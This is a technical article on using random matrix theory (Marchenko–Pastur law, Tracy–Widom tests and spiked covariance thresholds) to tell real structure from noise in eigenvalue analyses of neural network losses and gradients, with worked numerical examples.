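# Random matrix baselines for telling structure from noise in neural network training

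## How eigenvalues of training data are used, and why noise can look like structure

Random matrix theory is the mathematics of large tables of random numbers, and in particular of their eigenvalues, which measure how strong the patterns in a table are. Physicists began using it in the 1950s to model the energy levels of atomic nuclei. Statisticians use it to calculate how strong a pattern chance alone would produce, and so which patterns in real data need another explanation.

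Researchers who study how neural networks learn record a network's errors on thousands of inputs in a table, find which errors rise and fall together, and treat the strongest shared patterns as traces of something the network has learned. Sometimes they are right, but a table of pure noise also has a strongest pattern, often a surprisingly strong one. Interpreting the real table therefore requires a null model, which describes the data as they would be if the structure in question were absent.

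### Losses, gradients and checkpoints

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that measures the model's error. For a language model, the loss on one token (a word or piece of a word) is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

People usually plot the average loss over a whole dataset, but the loss on a single example can behave quite differently. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens and recorded its loss on individual tokens at successive checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). The average loss fell smoothly, but a typical token's loss stayed flat, dropped within a short stretch of training, and then levelled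 off. Different tokens dropped at very different times. In the cases they compared across runs with different random seeds, the same token dropped at about the same time in each run, so the timing is probably not an accident of one run. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) starts from the same contrast between individual and average loss, then clusters examples by the learning events they share.

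The per-example gradient is a list with one number for every parameter. Each number is the rate at which the example's loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. Training repeatedly averages the gradients of a batch of examples and uses the average to choose a small step that should lower the loss.

### Covariance and principal components

Suppose a researcher measures p variables n times each and records the results in a table X, with one row per variable and one column per measurement. The table's aspect ratio is γ = p/n. Researchers usually centre the data first by subtracting each row's mean from its entries. The covariance of two variables is then the average product of their centred values. It is positive when the two tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. Dividing it by both variables' standard deviations gives the correlation,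 which always lies between −1 and 1. The covariances together form the p × p sample covariance matrix, S = XXᵀ/n.

An eigenvector of S is a list of weights v, one per variable, for which Sv = λv; the number λ is its eigenvalue. If the weights are scaled so that their squares sum to 1, λ is the variance of the weighted sum of the variables over the n measurements. Principal component analysis (PCA), which goes back to Karl Pearson in 1901 and Harold Hotelling in 1933, finds the weighting with the largest possible variance, then the one with the largest variance among weightings at right angles to it, and so on. These weightings are the eigenvectors of S, in decreasing order of eigenvalue. Since the eigenvalues add up to the total variance, researchers often quote each one as a share of that total, and Johnstone, in *High Dimensional Statistical Inference and Random Matrices*, gives this as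 one standard approach to deciding how many components to keep.

A simple case shows why a large eigenvalue looks like evidence of structure. If k variables have variance 1, every pair of them has correlation ρ, and they are uncorrelated with the rest of the table, then weighting them equally and all other variables by zero gives an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 + (k − 1)ρ. For twenty variables with pairwise correlation 0.5, that eigenvalue is 10.5. If all variables in the table have variance 1 and no two are correlated, every eigenvalue is 1. An eigenvalue well above 1 therefore suggests a group of correlated variables, and the weights in its eigenvector show which variables belong to the group. This reasoning applies to the true covariances, but researchers only have estimates from n measurements.

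### Three data matrices

Work on training applies this machinery to several different tables, and the variables are not the same things in each.

In a checkpoint matrix, the variables are the losses of many examples and the measurements are checkpoints. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) took 10,000 tokens, each from a different text, and recorded the log-likelihood that models of several architectures gave to each one at dozens of snapshots during training. They then used PCA to draw all the models' paths in a shared two-dimensional plot. An eigenvector here is a pattern of change across tokens. Tokens with large weights of the same sign improve together, which may mean that the model learned one thing that helped with all of them. But most losses fall over training, so the leading eigenvector may describe little more than general improvement.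 The choice of checkpoints can also affect the result. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) compares logarithmically spaced checkpoints, evenly spaced ones and the two sets combined, and finds that the logarithmic set alone gives much the same picture as the combination. Wang and colleagues have since published a much larger table, which holds the loss trajectories of a million tokens.

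The perturbation matrix keeps the same variables but measures them across random parameter settings instead of over time. In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) start from one trained network, draw many random parameter settings near the trained one that keep the overall loss low, and record every example's loss at each draw. The loss kernel is the covariance matrix of these losses across draws. Two inputs with high covariance respond to the same parameter changes, which Adam and colleagues take as evidence that the network handles them similarly. An eigenvector with large weights on a group of inputs would then mean that the group depends on shared mechanisms inside the model. Most of their analysis uses correlations, which are unaffected by rescaling the loss. With raw covariances, the inputs whose losses vary most would dominate the leading eigenvectors.

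In the gradient matrix, the variables are now parameters, and each example supplies one measurement, its gradient at a single checkpoint. In *Spectral Lens*, Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026) computed gradients for 512 validation sequences with respect to one weight matrix of a language model. A square weight matrix in their 12-layer, width-768 models has about 590,000 entries, so γ is above 1,000. An eigenvector is a direction in parameter space, and a large eigenvalue means that many examples have large gradient components along it, with the same or opposite signs. *Spectral Lens* does not centre the gradients, so a component common to all 512 sequences counts as a pattern. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) subtracts the mean gradient first, which leaves only the differences between examples.

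Both of these gradient studies also summarize the spectrum with one number, the effective rank. It is the exponential of the entropy −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the k-th eigenvalue's share of the total. Ten equal eigenvalues give an effective rank of 10, and a single dominant one gives a value close to 1. *Fisher Rank Inflation* scores individual examples by deleting them one at a time and recording how much the effective rank falls.

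### A table and its transpose

A covariance matrix for 590,000 parameters has about 350 billion entries, but its eigenvalues can be found without computing it. The table X also has a Gram matrix, XᵀX, whose entries are the inner products between pairs of measurements. With 512 gradients, it is only 512 × 512. *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning* (2025) defines the two matrices together because they have the same nonzero eigenvalues. If XᵀXw = λw with λ not zero, multiplying both sides by X gives XXᵀ(Xw) = λ(Xw), so λ is also an eigenvalue of XXᵀ, with eigenvector Xw, up to length. The remaining eigenvalues of XXᵀ are all zero.

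Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories*, uses this trick to study parameter updates, the differences between consecutive checkpoints. For a model with 124 million parameters and a window of ten updates, a ten-by-ten matrix gives exactly the spectrum that would otherwise require a matrix with more than 10¹⁶ entries. Both matrices must use the same divisor and come from the same centred table, because subtracting each variable's mean gives a different spectrum from subtracting each measurement's mean.

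The shortcut saves computation. It does nothing for the shortage of measurements.

### A thousand examples with nothing in common

Johnstone gives an example with ten measurements of ten independent variables, all of variance 1, so every true eigenvalue is 1. In a typical sample, the estimated eigenvalues ranged from 0.003 to 3.07. Johnstone remarks that someone who didn't know the theory might conclude that the true eigenvalues differ widely.

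The effect is stronger in a table more like the ones above. Suppose a researcher measures the losses of 1,000 examples under 250 independent random perturbations of a trained model, so that p = 1,000, n = 250 and γ = 4. Suppose also that there is no structure, so each loss fluctuates independently of the others with variance 1. The true covariance matrix then has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and all 1,000 of its eigenvalues equal 1. In the sample covariance matrix, however, at least 750 eigenvalues are exactly zero, and the largest is near 9, the value the Marchenko–Pastur law gives for γ = 4.

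The zeros follow from the size of the Gram matrix. With 250 measurements, it has 250 eigenvalues, so the covariance matrix has at most 250 nonzero eigenvalues (249 after centring, which removes one degree of freedom). The total variance is still about 1,000, one unit per example, but it is spread over about 250 eigenvalues instead of 1,000, so they average about 4.

The 250 nonzero eigenvalues vary around their average of 4 because of the many small errors off the diagonal. With 250 measurements, the estimated covariance between two unrelated examples typically differs from zero by about 0.06. One error of that size would be unremarkable, but there are 999,000 off-diagonal entries. For a symmetric matrix, the squares of all the entries add up to the same total as the squares of all the eigenvalues. Here the diagonal contributes about 1,000 to that total and the off-diagonal errors about 4,000,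 which makes 5,000. If all 250 nonzero eigenvalues were 4, their squares would add up to only 4,000. The eigenvalues must therefore vary, with a standard deviation of about 2, and they actually range from roughly 1 to 9.

Every entry of the matrix can be nearly correct while the eigenvalues are badly wrong, which Couillet (2021) lists among the "large dimensional fallacies" in *Tomorrow's large dimensional AI*. Couillet adds that the problem persists even with a hundred measurements per variable. It is much milder there, with noise alone spreading the eigenvalues about 20 percent either side of 1. The same distortion affects data with real structure. In a simulation in *PCA in High Dimensions* (Johnstone and Paul, 2018), the true eigenvalues were spread evenly between 5 and 25, but the sample eigenvalues ranged from below 1 to above 50.

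PCA's choice of weights after seeing the data also explains the 9. If the researcher had fixed a weighting of the 1,000 losses beforehand, the sample variance of the weighted sum would usually have been within about 0.09 of the true value, 1, since 250 measurements are plenty for estimating the variance of one fixed combination. PCA instead searches over 1,000 adjustable weights for the combination that varies most across those 250 measurements, so it can find one in which chance fluctuations reinforce each other.

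### Interpreting noise and missing weak structure

An eigenvalue of 9 could be mistaken for a sign of 17 examples with a pairwise correlation of 0.5. A researcher who believed in such a group would sort the 1,000 examples by their weight in the top eigenvector and read those at the top of the list. Even in a random direction, the largest weights are about three times the typical weight, so some examples stand out, and a person reading twenty of them can usually think of something they share. The effective rank can be misread in a similar way. Its true value here is 1,000, but the sample value cannot exceed 250, which could look like evidence that the network's behaviour varies along relatively few dimensions.

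Real structure can also be mistaken for noise. Johnstone describes a 1989 example in which Brown simulated stock returns with four common factors. With 80 time periods and between 50 and 200 stocks, only the market-wide factor stood out in the sample eigenvalues. The other three were hard to distinguish from eigenvalues produced by noise.

The same can happen among the 1,000 examples. Suppose 100 of them have a true pairwise correlation of 0.015, far too small to notice in any one pair. Their shared pattern has a true eigenvalue of about 2.5, well above the others, which are about 1, yet no sample eigenvalue separates from the rest. Johnstone and Paul write that the largest sample eigenvalue is then "of no use" for detecting the pattern. The researcher could still detect it given a reason to name those 100 examples in advance, because the sample variance of their equally weighted sum would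 be near 2.5, whereas noise alone would give 1 to within about 0.09.

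## The eigenvalues that pure noise produces

The zeros, the spread and the 9 in the example of 1,000 unrelated losses all follow from a theorem that Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur published in 1967. Suppose the entries of a p × n table are independent, with mean 0 and the same variance σ², and let p and n grow together so that p/n approaches a fixed γ. The histogram of the eigenvalues of S = XXᵀ/n then settles to a fixed curve, the Marchenko–Pastur law. Its density is

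f(x) = √((b − x)(x − a)) / (2πγσ²x) for x between a and b,

where a = σ²(1 − √γ)² and b = σ²(1 + √γ)². The stretch from a to b is the bulk, and b is its edge. When γ is greater than 1, this curve accounts for only a fraction 1/γ of the eigenvalues, and the rest are exactly zero.

With γ = 4 and σ² = 1, the bulk runs from 1 to 9. Its density peaks at 1.8 and then falls slowly, so a plot of pure noise has a long right-hand slope that can look like a series of progressively stronger patterns. The law applies to a single large table, not just to an average over many. Couillet plots histograms for γ = 1/4 with p rising from 50 to 1,000, and they get closer to the predicted curve, which runs from 0.25 to 2.25.

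### Where the square root comes from

The usual proof uses a function called the Stieltjes transform, g(z) = (1/p) Σ 1/(z − λᵢ), which diverges as z approaches an eigenvalue. If z is a complex number just below the real axis at x, the imaginary part of g(z) is approximately π times the density of eigenvalues near x, so finding g is enough to find the density.

Rice (2026), in *Spurious Information in Large Markets*, gives a short derivation. Take σ² = 1 and write S as a sum of n pieces xₜxₜᵀ/n, one for each measurement. Let G = (z − S)⁻¹, so that g is the trace of G divided by p. Taking the trace of zG − SG = I gives

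zpg − Σₜ xₜᵀGxₜ/n = p.

The terms in the sum are awkward because G depends on every xₜ. But if Gₜ is the same matrix computed without measurement t, an exact identity (the Sherman–Morrison formula) gives

xₜᵀGxₜ/n = hₜ/(1 − hₜ), where hₜ = xₜᵀGₜxₜ/n.

Now xₜ and Gₜ are independent. In hₜ the chance variations of p coordinates largely cancel, which leaves the trace of Gₜ divided by n. Leaving out one measurement of many hardly changes the trace, so hₜ is close to γg for every t. Substituting this and dividing by p gives zg − g/(1 − γg) = 1, which rearranges to

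γzg² − (z − 1 + γ)g + 1 = 0.

This is a quadratic equation in g, and its solutions contain the square root of (z − 1 + γ)² − 4γz, which factorises as (z − a)(z − b). For γ = 4 it is (z − 1)(z − 9). When z is a real number between 1 and 9, this product is negative, so g has an imaginary part, and dividing that part by π gives the density. Outside the interval, the square root is real and the density is zero. *Proof Methods in Random Matrix Theory* (2022) proves that only one of the quadratic's two solutions can be the Stieltjes transform of a probability distribution on the non-negative numbers.

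The derivation is mostly algebra, and the noise assumption enters where hₜ becomes nearly constant. *A short proof of the Marchenko-Pastur theorem* (Yaskov, 2015) takes essentially that property as its hypothesis. The measurements must be independent, and the variables must be uncorrelated with equal variance, but the variables within one measurement need not be fully independent or Gaussian. For independent variables, Yaskov shows that the property is equivalent to the Lindeberg condition, which rules out noise whose variance comes mostly from rare, very large values.

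The squared length of each measurement, divided by p, should therefore be nearly the same for all measurements, which is easy to check on real data. *Concentration of measure and spectra of random matrices* (2009) recommends checking this, at least on a graph, before applying random matrix results. In the perturbation example with Gaussian noise, the 1,000 squared deviations at each draw should average 1, give or take about 0.05. If some perturbations disturb every loss and others disturb almost none, the averages will vary much more, and the law can fail even though no two losses are correlated.

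### The largest eigenvalue of a finite table

The edge b is the limit for large tables, and in a finite table the largest noise eigenvalue falls slightly above or below it. Near b the density is proportional to √(b − x), so roughly pε^(3/2) eigenvalues lie within a distance ε of the edge. This number is about one when ε is of order p^(−2/3), so the largest eigenvalue fluctuates on that scale.

This heuristic comes from Johnstone (2001), in *On the distribution of the largest eigenvalue in principal components analysis*, along with a proof of the exact limit for real Gaussian noise of variance 1. Define a centre and a scale by

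μ = (√(n − 1) + √p)² and τ = (√(n − 1) + √p)(1/√(n − 1) + 1/√p)^(1/3),

exchanging n and p if n is the smaller. Then (nλ₁ − μ)/τ, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of S, approaches the Tracy–Widom law. Craig Tracy and Harold Widom had found this distribution while studying symmetric Gaussian matrices. It comes in three versions, which *The Distributions of Random Matrix Theory* sets out together, and tables of real numbers need the one called order 1. Its distribution function is

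F₁(s) = exp{−½ ∫ₛ^∞ [q(x) + (x − s)q(x)²] dx},

where q solves the differential equation q″ = xq + 2q³ and behaves like a standard special function, the Airy function, for large x. In practice people look the values up. The mean is −1.21 and the standard deviation 1.27, with 95 percent of the distribution below 0.98 and 99 percent below 2.02.

This gives a test of the null hypothesis that the table is pure noise. At the 5 percent level, the researcher rejects that hypothesis if λ₁ exceeds σ²(μ + 0.98τ)/n.

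Ma (2012), in *Accuracy of the Tracy-Widom limits for the extreme eigenvalues*, improved the constants by using n − ½ and p − ½ in place of n − 1 and p. The approximation error then shrinks like min(n, p) to the power −2/3 instead of −1/3. For n = 250 and p = 1,000, Ma's constants give a centre of 8.991 and a scale of 0.087 after division by n, so the 5 percent critical value is about 9.08. Johnstone's constants also give 9.08, or 9.07 if one forgets to exchange n and p. If the researcher first subtracts each loss's mean, n becomes 249 everywhere, including in the divisor of S, and the critical value is 9.10. The largest noise eigenvalue averages about 8.89 with a standard deviation of 0.11, so a value of 9.3 would be strong evidence against the null, though on a plot it would look like the end of the bulk.

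The choice of constants matters more when one side of the table is short. Ma simulated 40,000 noise tables of 10,000 × 10, the shape of a table recording 10,000 examples at ten checkpoints, though the simulation ignores the correlation between checkpoints. Half of the largest eigenvalues should fall below the law's median. With the old constants 58 percent did, and with the new ones 50 percent. At the 95 percent point, which a test would use, the figures were 96.7 and 95.4 percent, so the old constants made the test somewhat too cautious. Even for 2 × 2 tables, the new constants gave 95.3 percent. For Johnstone's ten-by-ten table, the approximation predicts a largest eigenvalue of about 3.2 on average and a critical value of 4.3, so the observed 3.07 was ordinary for noise.

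Real tables often have a few eigenvalues that are obviously too large to be noise, and a researcher then needs to test the next one. Johnstone proved that if r true eigenvalues exceed the rest, the sample eigenvalue of rank r + 1 tends to be smaller than the largest one from pure noise with p − r variables. A researcher can therefore set the top r aside and compare the next with this smaller null, and the test will be conservative. Johnstone did this with 162 recordings of a speech sound, each described by 256 frequencies. Three eigenvalues were much larger than the rest. The fourth was 3,447 in Johnstone's undivided units, against an approximate 99th percentile of 1,768 for noise, and the test also rejected the null for the eigenvalues after it, down to the twelfth.

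### Estimating the noise level

All these thresholds are multiples of σ², which the example set to 1. Researchers usually have to estimate σ² from the table they are testing, and the Tracy–Widom law is so narrow that small errors matter. In the example, an estimate 1 percent too low moves the critical value from 9.08 to 8.98 and raises the false-positive rate from 5 percent to nearly 20 percent. An estimate 2 percent too low raises the rate to nearly 50 percent, while an estimate 1 percent too high lowers it to 1 percent.

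If the whole table is noise, the average of all p eigenvalues estimates the noise variance well, with a random error of about 0.3 percent in the example. The average has to include the 750 zeros, because the nonzero eigenvalues alone average 4, which would put the edge at 36. A real pattern inflates the average. For example, a single sample eigenvalue of 50 raises it to 1.05 and the edge to 9.44, which could hide a weaker pattern.

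The obvious remedy, removing the K eigenvalues that look like signal and dividing the sum of the rest by p − K, underestimates σ² because PCA's leading directions also contain chance variance, which is removed along with the signal. Kritchman and Nadler (2008), in *Determining the number of components in a factor model*, calculate a shortfall of roughly 1/n, as a fraction of σ², for each strong signal. To correct it, they start from a first guess at σ², calculate how much noise each leading eigenvalue contains, add that amount back to the noise, and re-estimate σ². They repeat these steps, usually fewer than ten times.

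Their simulations include a case very close to the running example, with p = 1,024, n = 256 and two strong signals. A test designed to err 0.5 percent of the time wrongly detected a third component in 4.3 percent of 1,000 runs with the simple estimate, and in 0.6 percent with the corrected one. When they kept γ at 4 but cut n to 16, the simple estimate led to the right number of components in only 61 percent of runs, compared with 99 percent for the corrected one.

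Passemier, Li and Yao (2013), in *On estimation of the noise variance in high-dimensional probabilistic principal component analysis*, later proved a formula for the bias. If the m signals have variances α₁, …, αₘ above the noise, the simple estimate falls short by about

σ²γ(m + σ² Σ 1/αᵢ)/(p − m),

so weak signals cause more bias than strong ones. In a simulation with four signals, p = 150, n = 100 and a true σ² of 3, the simple estimate averaged 2.84 and their corrected one 2.99. The correction performed about as well as Kritchman and Nadler's, and clearly better than two estimators based on medians.

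Medians remain popular because a few large eigenvalues hardly move them. *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)* (2013) estimates the noise level from the median singular value, though its subject is removing noise from a matrix rather than testing. Singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of XXᵀ. With γ = 4, the median of all 1,000 eigenvalues is zero, so one has to compare the median of the 250 nonzero ones with the median of the bulk.

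The choice of σ² is sometimes looser in machine learning. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (Ettori, 2026) compresses networks by keeping only the directions in a layer's activation covariance whose eigenvalues lie above the Marchenko–Pastur edge. The method initially sets σ² to a quantile of the eigenvalues. Quantiles near the median gave the best balance between size and accuracy, while higher ones removed too much and reduced accuracy. This is a reasonable way to tune a compression method, but it does not estimate the noise, so the directions above the resulting edge have not passed a statistical test.

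### When some variables are noisier than others

The losses of different examples rarely have the same variance. A model may predict one token confidently under every perturbation but be unsure of another, so the loss on the second token varies widely. Marchenko and Pastur's paper already covered unequal variances. The curve then depends on all the true eigenvalues, which are the variances when the variables are uncorrelated, and the equation for g usually has to be solved numerically.

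The edge is easier to find. Lee and Schnelli (2014), in *Tracy-Widom Distribution for the Largest Eigenvalue of Real Sample Covariance Matrices*, give it in two steps. Let t run over the true eigenvalues, and find the number ξ, between 0 and 1 divided by the largest t, for which

average of (tξ/(1 − tξ))² = 1/γ.

The edge is then

E = (1/ξ)(1 + γ × average of tξ/(1 − tξ)).

If every t is 1, this gives ξ = 1/(1 + √γ) and the familiar edge (1 + √γ)².

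Suppose 900 of the 1,000 losses have variance 0.5 and the other 100 have variance 5.5, with all of them still uncorrelated. The average variance is still 1, so a researcher who assumed equal variances would put the edge at 9, but the formula gives 16.6. Roughly thirty noise eigenvalues would lie above 9, and their eigenvectors would put most of their weight on the 100 volatile examples. Those examples might well have something in common, such as being hard to predict, and a reader could easily mistake them for a group that depends on a shared mechanism.

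A milder version of this doubt applies to Johnstone's speech data. The rejected null hypothesis was that all the remaining true eigenvalues are equal, and Johnstone concludes only that the variances really do differ. The extra eigenvalues may not each reflect a separate pattern in speech.

Lee and Schnelli show that the Tracy–Widom law still holds around the shifted edge, with a different scale, if the largest variances are not too far above the rest. Using this result requires knowing the true noise variances. When these are unknown, they suggest the ratio (λ₁ − λ₂)/(λ₂ − λ₃), in which both the edge and the scale cancel. Its null distribution has been established for complex-valued data, and they expect the same for real data. One weakness of the ratio is that two real patterns of similar strength would make its numerator small.

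The edge formula also applies to Gaussian noise that is correlated across variables, since it uses only the true eigenvalues. The analyst then has to decide which correlations count as noise. The same issue arises in denoising, where *ScreeNOT* (2020) replaces the simple white-noise threshold with a more complicated one for correlated noise.

A common shortcut is to analyse correlations instead, as Adam and colleagues mostly do with the loss kernel, which removes the problem of the 100 volatile losses. Johnstone noted in 2001 that the theorem did not directly cover this case, and suggested multiplying each standardised variable by a random length to restore its Gaussian form. Bao, Pan and Zhou (2011), in *Tracy-Widom law for the extreme eigenvalues of sample correlation matrices*, then proved that the usual law and constants hold for correlation matrices. Their proof assumes independent variables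 with symmetric, light-tailed distributions and γ below 1, so it does not cover the running example.

Standardising equalises total variances, so noise variances can still differ when there is real structure. If a shared pattern accounts for half the variance of some losses, their noise has variance 0.5 after standardising, while the noise in unrelated losses has variance 1. Standardising also doesn't correct for some measurements being noisier than others, because it rescales the rows of the table and leaves differences between columns in place.

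### Noise that is not Gaussian

Johnstone's proof was for Gaussian noise, and losses are often skewed. Mathematicians have since shown that the limit is the same for a wide range of distributions, a property called universality. *Universality for the largest eigenvalue of sample covariance matrices with general population* (2013) extended it to many cases with unequal variances. Ding and Yang (2016), in *A necessary and sufficient condition for edge universality*, found exactly where it stops. If x is one standardised entry of the noise table, the Tracy–Widom law holds if and only if

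s⁴ × P(|x| ≥ s) → 0 as s grows.

A Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom satisfies this condition, but one with three does not. When the condition fails, the probability that the largest eigenvalue exceeds a fixed level does not vanish as the table grows, however far above the edge that level is. A single extreme entry is enough to produce such an eigenvalue.

The bulk of the eigenvalues follows the Marchenko–Pastur curve under weaker conditions than the largest eigenvalue requires. For independent entries with a common distribution, finite variance is enough. A histogram can therefore match the curve almost perfectly even when the curve's upper end is useless as a threshold, so a good fit to the bulk does not validate a test of the largest eigenvalue.

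All of these universality theorems still assume that the measurements are independent, which successive checkpoints are not. The theorems also hold in the limit of large tables, so they don't guarantee that a table of 250 draws is large enough when the noise only just satisfies the condition.

### What a rejection means

When an eigenvalue exceeds the critical value, the table is unlikely to have come from the null. The null assumes no shared patterns, known or equal noise variances, independent measurements and moderate tails, and any of these assumptions could be false. A failure to reject the null does not rule out a weak pattern.

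Comparing the whole spectrum with the predicted curve can help separate the explanations. Johnstone recommends Kenneth Wachter's plot of the ordered eigenvalues against the values the law predicts for each rank. If the noise model is right apart from a few strong patterns, most points fall on a straight line and a handful rise above it. If the bulk bends away from the line, the noise model is wrong, and the edge it predicts is probably wrong too.

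Granziol (2020), in *Beyond Random Matrix Theory for Deep Networks*, found a severe case of this in an image classifier's generalised Gauss–Newton matrix. This matrix measures the curvature of the loss and, much like a gradient covariance, is built from derivatives for individual examples. When there are more parameters than examples, the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts a block of zero eigenvalues, then a gap, then a bulk. The network's eigenvalues were concentrated near zero and tailed off with no gap. No choice of σ² would reproduce that shape, and Granziol argues that a network with around ten million parameters is too large for finite-size effects to explain the mismatch.

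Granziol also tried products of random matrices, and random matrices with many entries set to zero. Both resembled the observed spectra more closely, although neither contains anything learned, so the difference may not come from learning.

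## How weak a structure can be detected, and how biased the detected part is

The 100 examples with a pairwise correlation of 0.015 share a real pattern with a true eigenvalue of about 2.5, but it is too weak to see in the sample eigenvalues. Johnstone's 2001 paper proposed the spiked covariance model for studying how strong a pattern must be to become visible. In this model, all the true eigenvalues equal the noise variance except for a small, fixed number of larger ones, called spikes, and each spike comes from a real shared pattern.

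### The threshold

Take the noise variance to be 1 and write ℓ for the size of a spike. As the table grows with γ fixed, the spike produces an outlier only if

ℓ > 1 + √γ,

and the outlier then settles at

λ = ℓ(1 + γ/(ℓ − 1)).

If the spike is below the detection threshold, the largest sample eigenvalue goes to the edge, (1 + √γ)², as it would in pure noise. With 1,000 examples and 250 draws, γ is 4 and the threshold is 3. A spike of 4 appears at about 9.33, just above the edge at 9.

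Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, proved this for complex-valued Gaussian data with at least as many measurements as variables. They also showed that below the threshold the largest eigenvalue has the same Tracy–Widom fluctuations as in pure noise, so that eigenvalue alone carries almost no information about the spike. They conjectured that real data have the same threshold. Baik and Silverstein (2006), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, proved this conjecture for every aspect ratio and for non-Gaussian data with a finite fourth moment. Debashis Paul independently obtained the same limits for real Gaussian data with γ below 1.

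The limits are fairly accurate in tables of ordinary size. Baik and Silverstein simulated 1,000 measurements of 2,000 variables with spikes of 3 and 4, for which the formula predicts outliers at 6 and 6.67. The simulated outliers were at 5.85 and 6.40 for Gaussian data, and at 6.01 and 6.73 for data made only of +1s and −1s.

Their simulation also included a true eigenvalue of 0.1, which had no visible effect. An eigenvalue below 1 belongs to a combination of variables that varies less than the noise. The sum of two losses can be such a combination when one loss tends to rise as the other falls. With 2,000 measurements of 1,000 variables, the same eigenvalue produced an outlier below the bulk, at 0.044. When there are more variables than measurements, as in the running example, the spectrum does not reveal such trade-offs.

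### Why weak patterns disappear

Baik and colleagues wrote that the critical value came out of their computations and that they did not yet have an intuitive reason for it. For Gaussian data a short calculation gives one. Rotate the variables so that the shared pattern becomes a single variable with variance ℓ. The other p − 1 variables are then pure noise. Write μ₁, …, μₙ for the eigenvalues of their Gram matrix, divided by n. Eliminating the noise variables from the equation Sv = λv leaves one condition on λ, up to chance errors that vanish in a large table:

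1/ℓ = (1/n) Σ 1/(λ − μᵢ).

When λ is far above all the noise eigenvalues, the right-hand side is small. It grows as λ falls towards the edge, but only reaches 1/(1 + √γ) because the noise eigenvalues thin out there. If they were densely packed at the edge, the right-hand side would grow without limit, and even a tiny spike would have a solution outside the bulk. For γ = 4, 1/(1 + √γ) is 1/3. A spike of 2.5 requires a value of 0.4, so no eigenvalue above the edge satisfies the condition. A spike of 4 requires 0.25, which occurs at λ = 9.33.

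### How large a group has to be

A group of m examples with pairwise correlation ρ has a spike of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, so it produces an outlier only if

m > 1 + √γ/ρ.

In the running example, a group with ρ = 0.5 needs at least 6 members to be detected, one with ρ = 0.1 needs 22, and one with ρ = 0.02 needs 102. Adding draws lowers these minimums slowly, because the threshold depends on the square root of γ. For ρ = 0.1, quadrupling the draws to 1,000 reduces the minimum from 22 members to 12, and quadrupling them again reduces it to 7.

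Adding examples can make a group easier or harder to detect. If the researcher adds 9,000 examples unrelated to the group and keeps 250 draws, the minimum detectable group size rises from 22 to 65. If the new examples contain group members in the same proportion as the old ones, the group becomes ten times larger while the minimum only triples, so the group is easier to detect.

These minimums apply to very large tables, and a real test needs a larger group. A group of 22 has a spike of 3.1, and its outlier should be near 9.005. That is well within the range of noise, for which the 5 percent critical value is 9.08. Paul showed that an outlier's fluctuations are approximately Gaussian, a result that *Central limit theorems for eigenvalues in a spiked population model* (2008) builds on. For real Gaussian data their standard deviation is

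ℓ√(2(1 − γ/(ℓ − 1)²)/n).

For a spike of 4 this is 0.27, so the eigenvalue would exceed 9.08 in roughly 80 percent of tables. Detecting the group 95 percent of the time requires a spike of about 4.5, which corresponds to a group of 36 members.

All of this assumes independent measurements. In *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017) needed a mapping from true to sample eigenvalues for the gradients of a network's outputs. The results they found required independent inputs, and they knew of no extension to correlated ones.

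### A common mistake with the threshold

The threshold takes different forms depending on which quantity the researcher has in hand:

| Quantity | Compare it with | Value for γ = 4 and σ² = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True eigenvalue, ℓ | σ²(1 + √γ) | 3 |
| Variance the pattern adds to the noise, θ = ℓ − σ² | σ²√γ | 2 |
| Sample eigenvalue, λ | σ²(1 + √γ)² | 9 |

People often compare a true eigenvalue with the bulk edge, which applies only to sample eigenvalues. *EigenShield* (Darabi, Naik and colleagues, 2025) makes this mistake in an appendix. The paper's method defends models that process both images and text against adversarial attacks by keeping only some of the directions in which image representations vary. The main text correctly compares the added variance with σ²√γ, but the appendix gives the threshold for the spike as (1 + √γ)² times the noise variance. At γ = 4, that would raise the threshold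 for a true eigenvalue from 3 to 9 times the noise variance, and the smallest detectable group with ρ = 0.1 from 22 members to 82. The mistake probably does little harm to the defence, which rightly compares sample eigenvalues with the edge.

Ettori makes a smaller error, defining a spike by the variance it adds but comparing that variance with σ²(1 + √γ), which is too high by σ². The correct threshold for added variance is σ²√γ. Loftus (2026) has the correct condition in *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality*, which uses the spectra of weight matrices to detect wrong labels in training data.

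With γ fixed, the outlier's eigenvector does not converge to the direction of the true pattern, and the error can be large. Darabi and colleagues also state in their appendix that it does converge, which would be true with far more measurements than variables.

### How much of the eigenvector is real

The cosine of the angle between the true and sample eigenvectors measures how well they agree. Its square is the share of the sample eigenvector's squared length that lies along the true pattern. For a spike above the threshold it tends to

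c² = (1 − γ/(ℓ − 1)²)/(1 + γ/(ℓ − 1)),

and below the threshold it tends to zero. *A Guide for Sparse PCA* gives an equivalent form that is easier to compute by hand. With ω = ℓ − 1, it is (ω² − γ)/(ω² + γω). For a spike of 4 and γ = 4, this is (9 − 4)/(9 + 12), or about 0.24. The other 76 percent of the squared length points in a random direction. Johnstone and Lu (2009), in *Sparse Principal Components Analysis*, proved for a simple model that the leading eigenvector converges to the true one if and only if p/n goes to zero.

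The table gives the limits for several groups in the running example, all with ρ = 0.1.

| Members | True eigenvalue | Sample eigenvalue | Squared cosine | True variance along the sample eigenvector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 3.1 | 9.00 | 0.03 | 1.07 |
| 31 | 4 | 9.33 | 0.24 | 1.71 |
| 51 | 6 | 10.80 | 0.47 | 3.33 |
| 91 | 10 | 14.44 | 0.66 | 6.92 |
| 491 | 50 | 54.08 | 0.92 | 46.2 |

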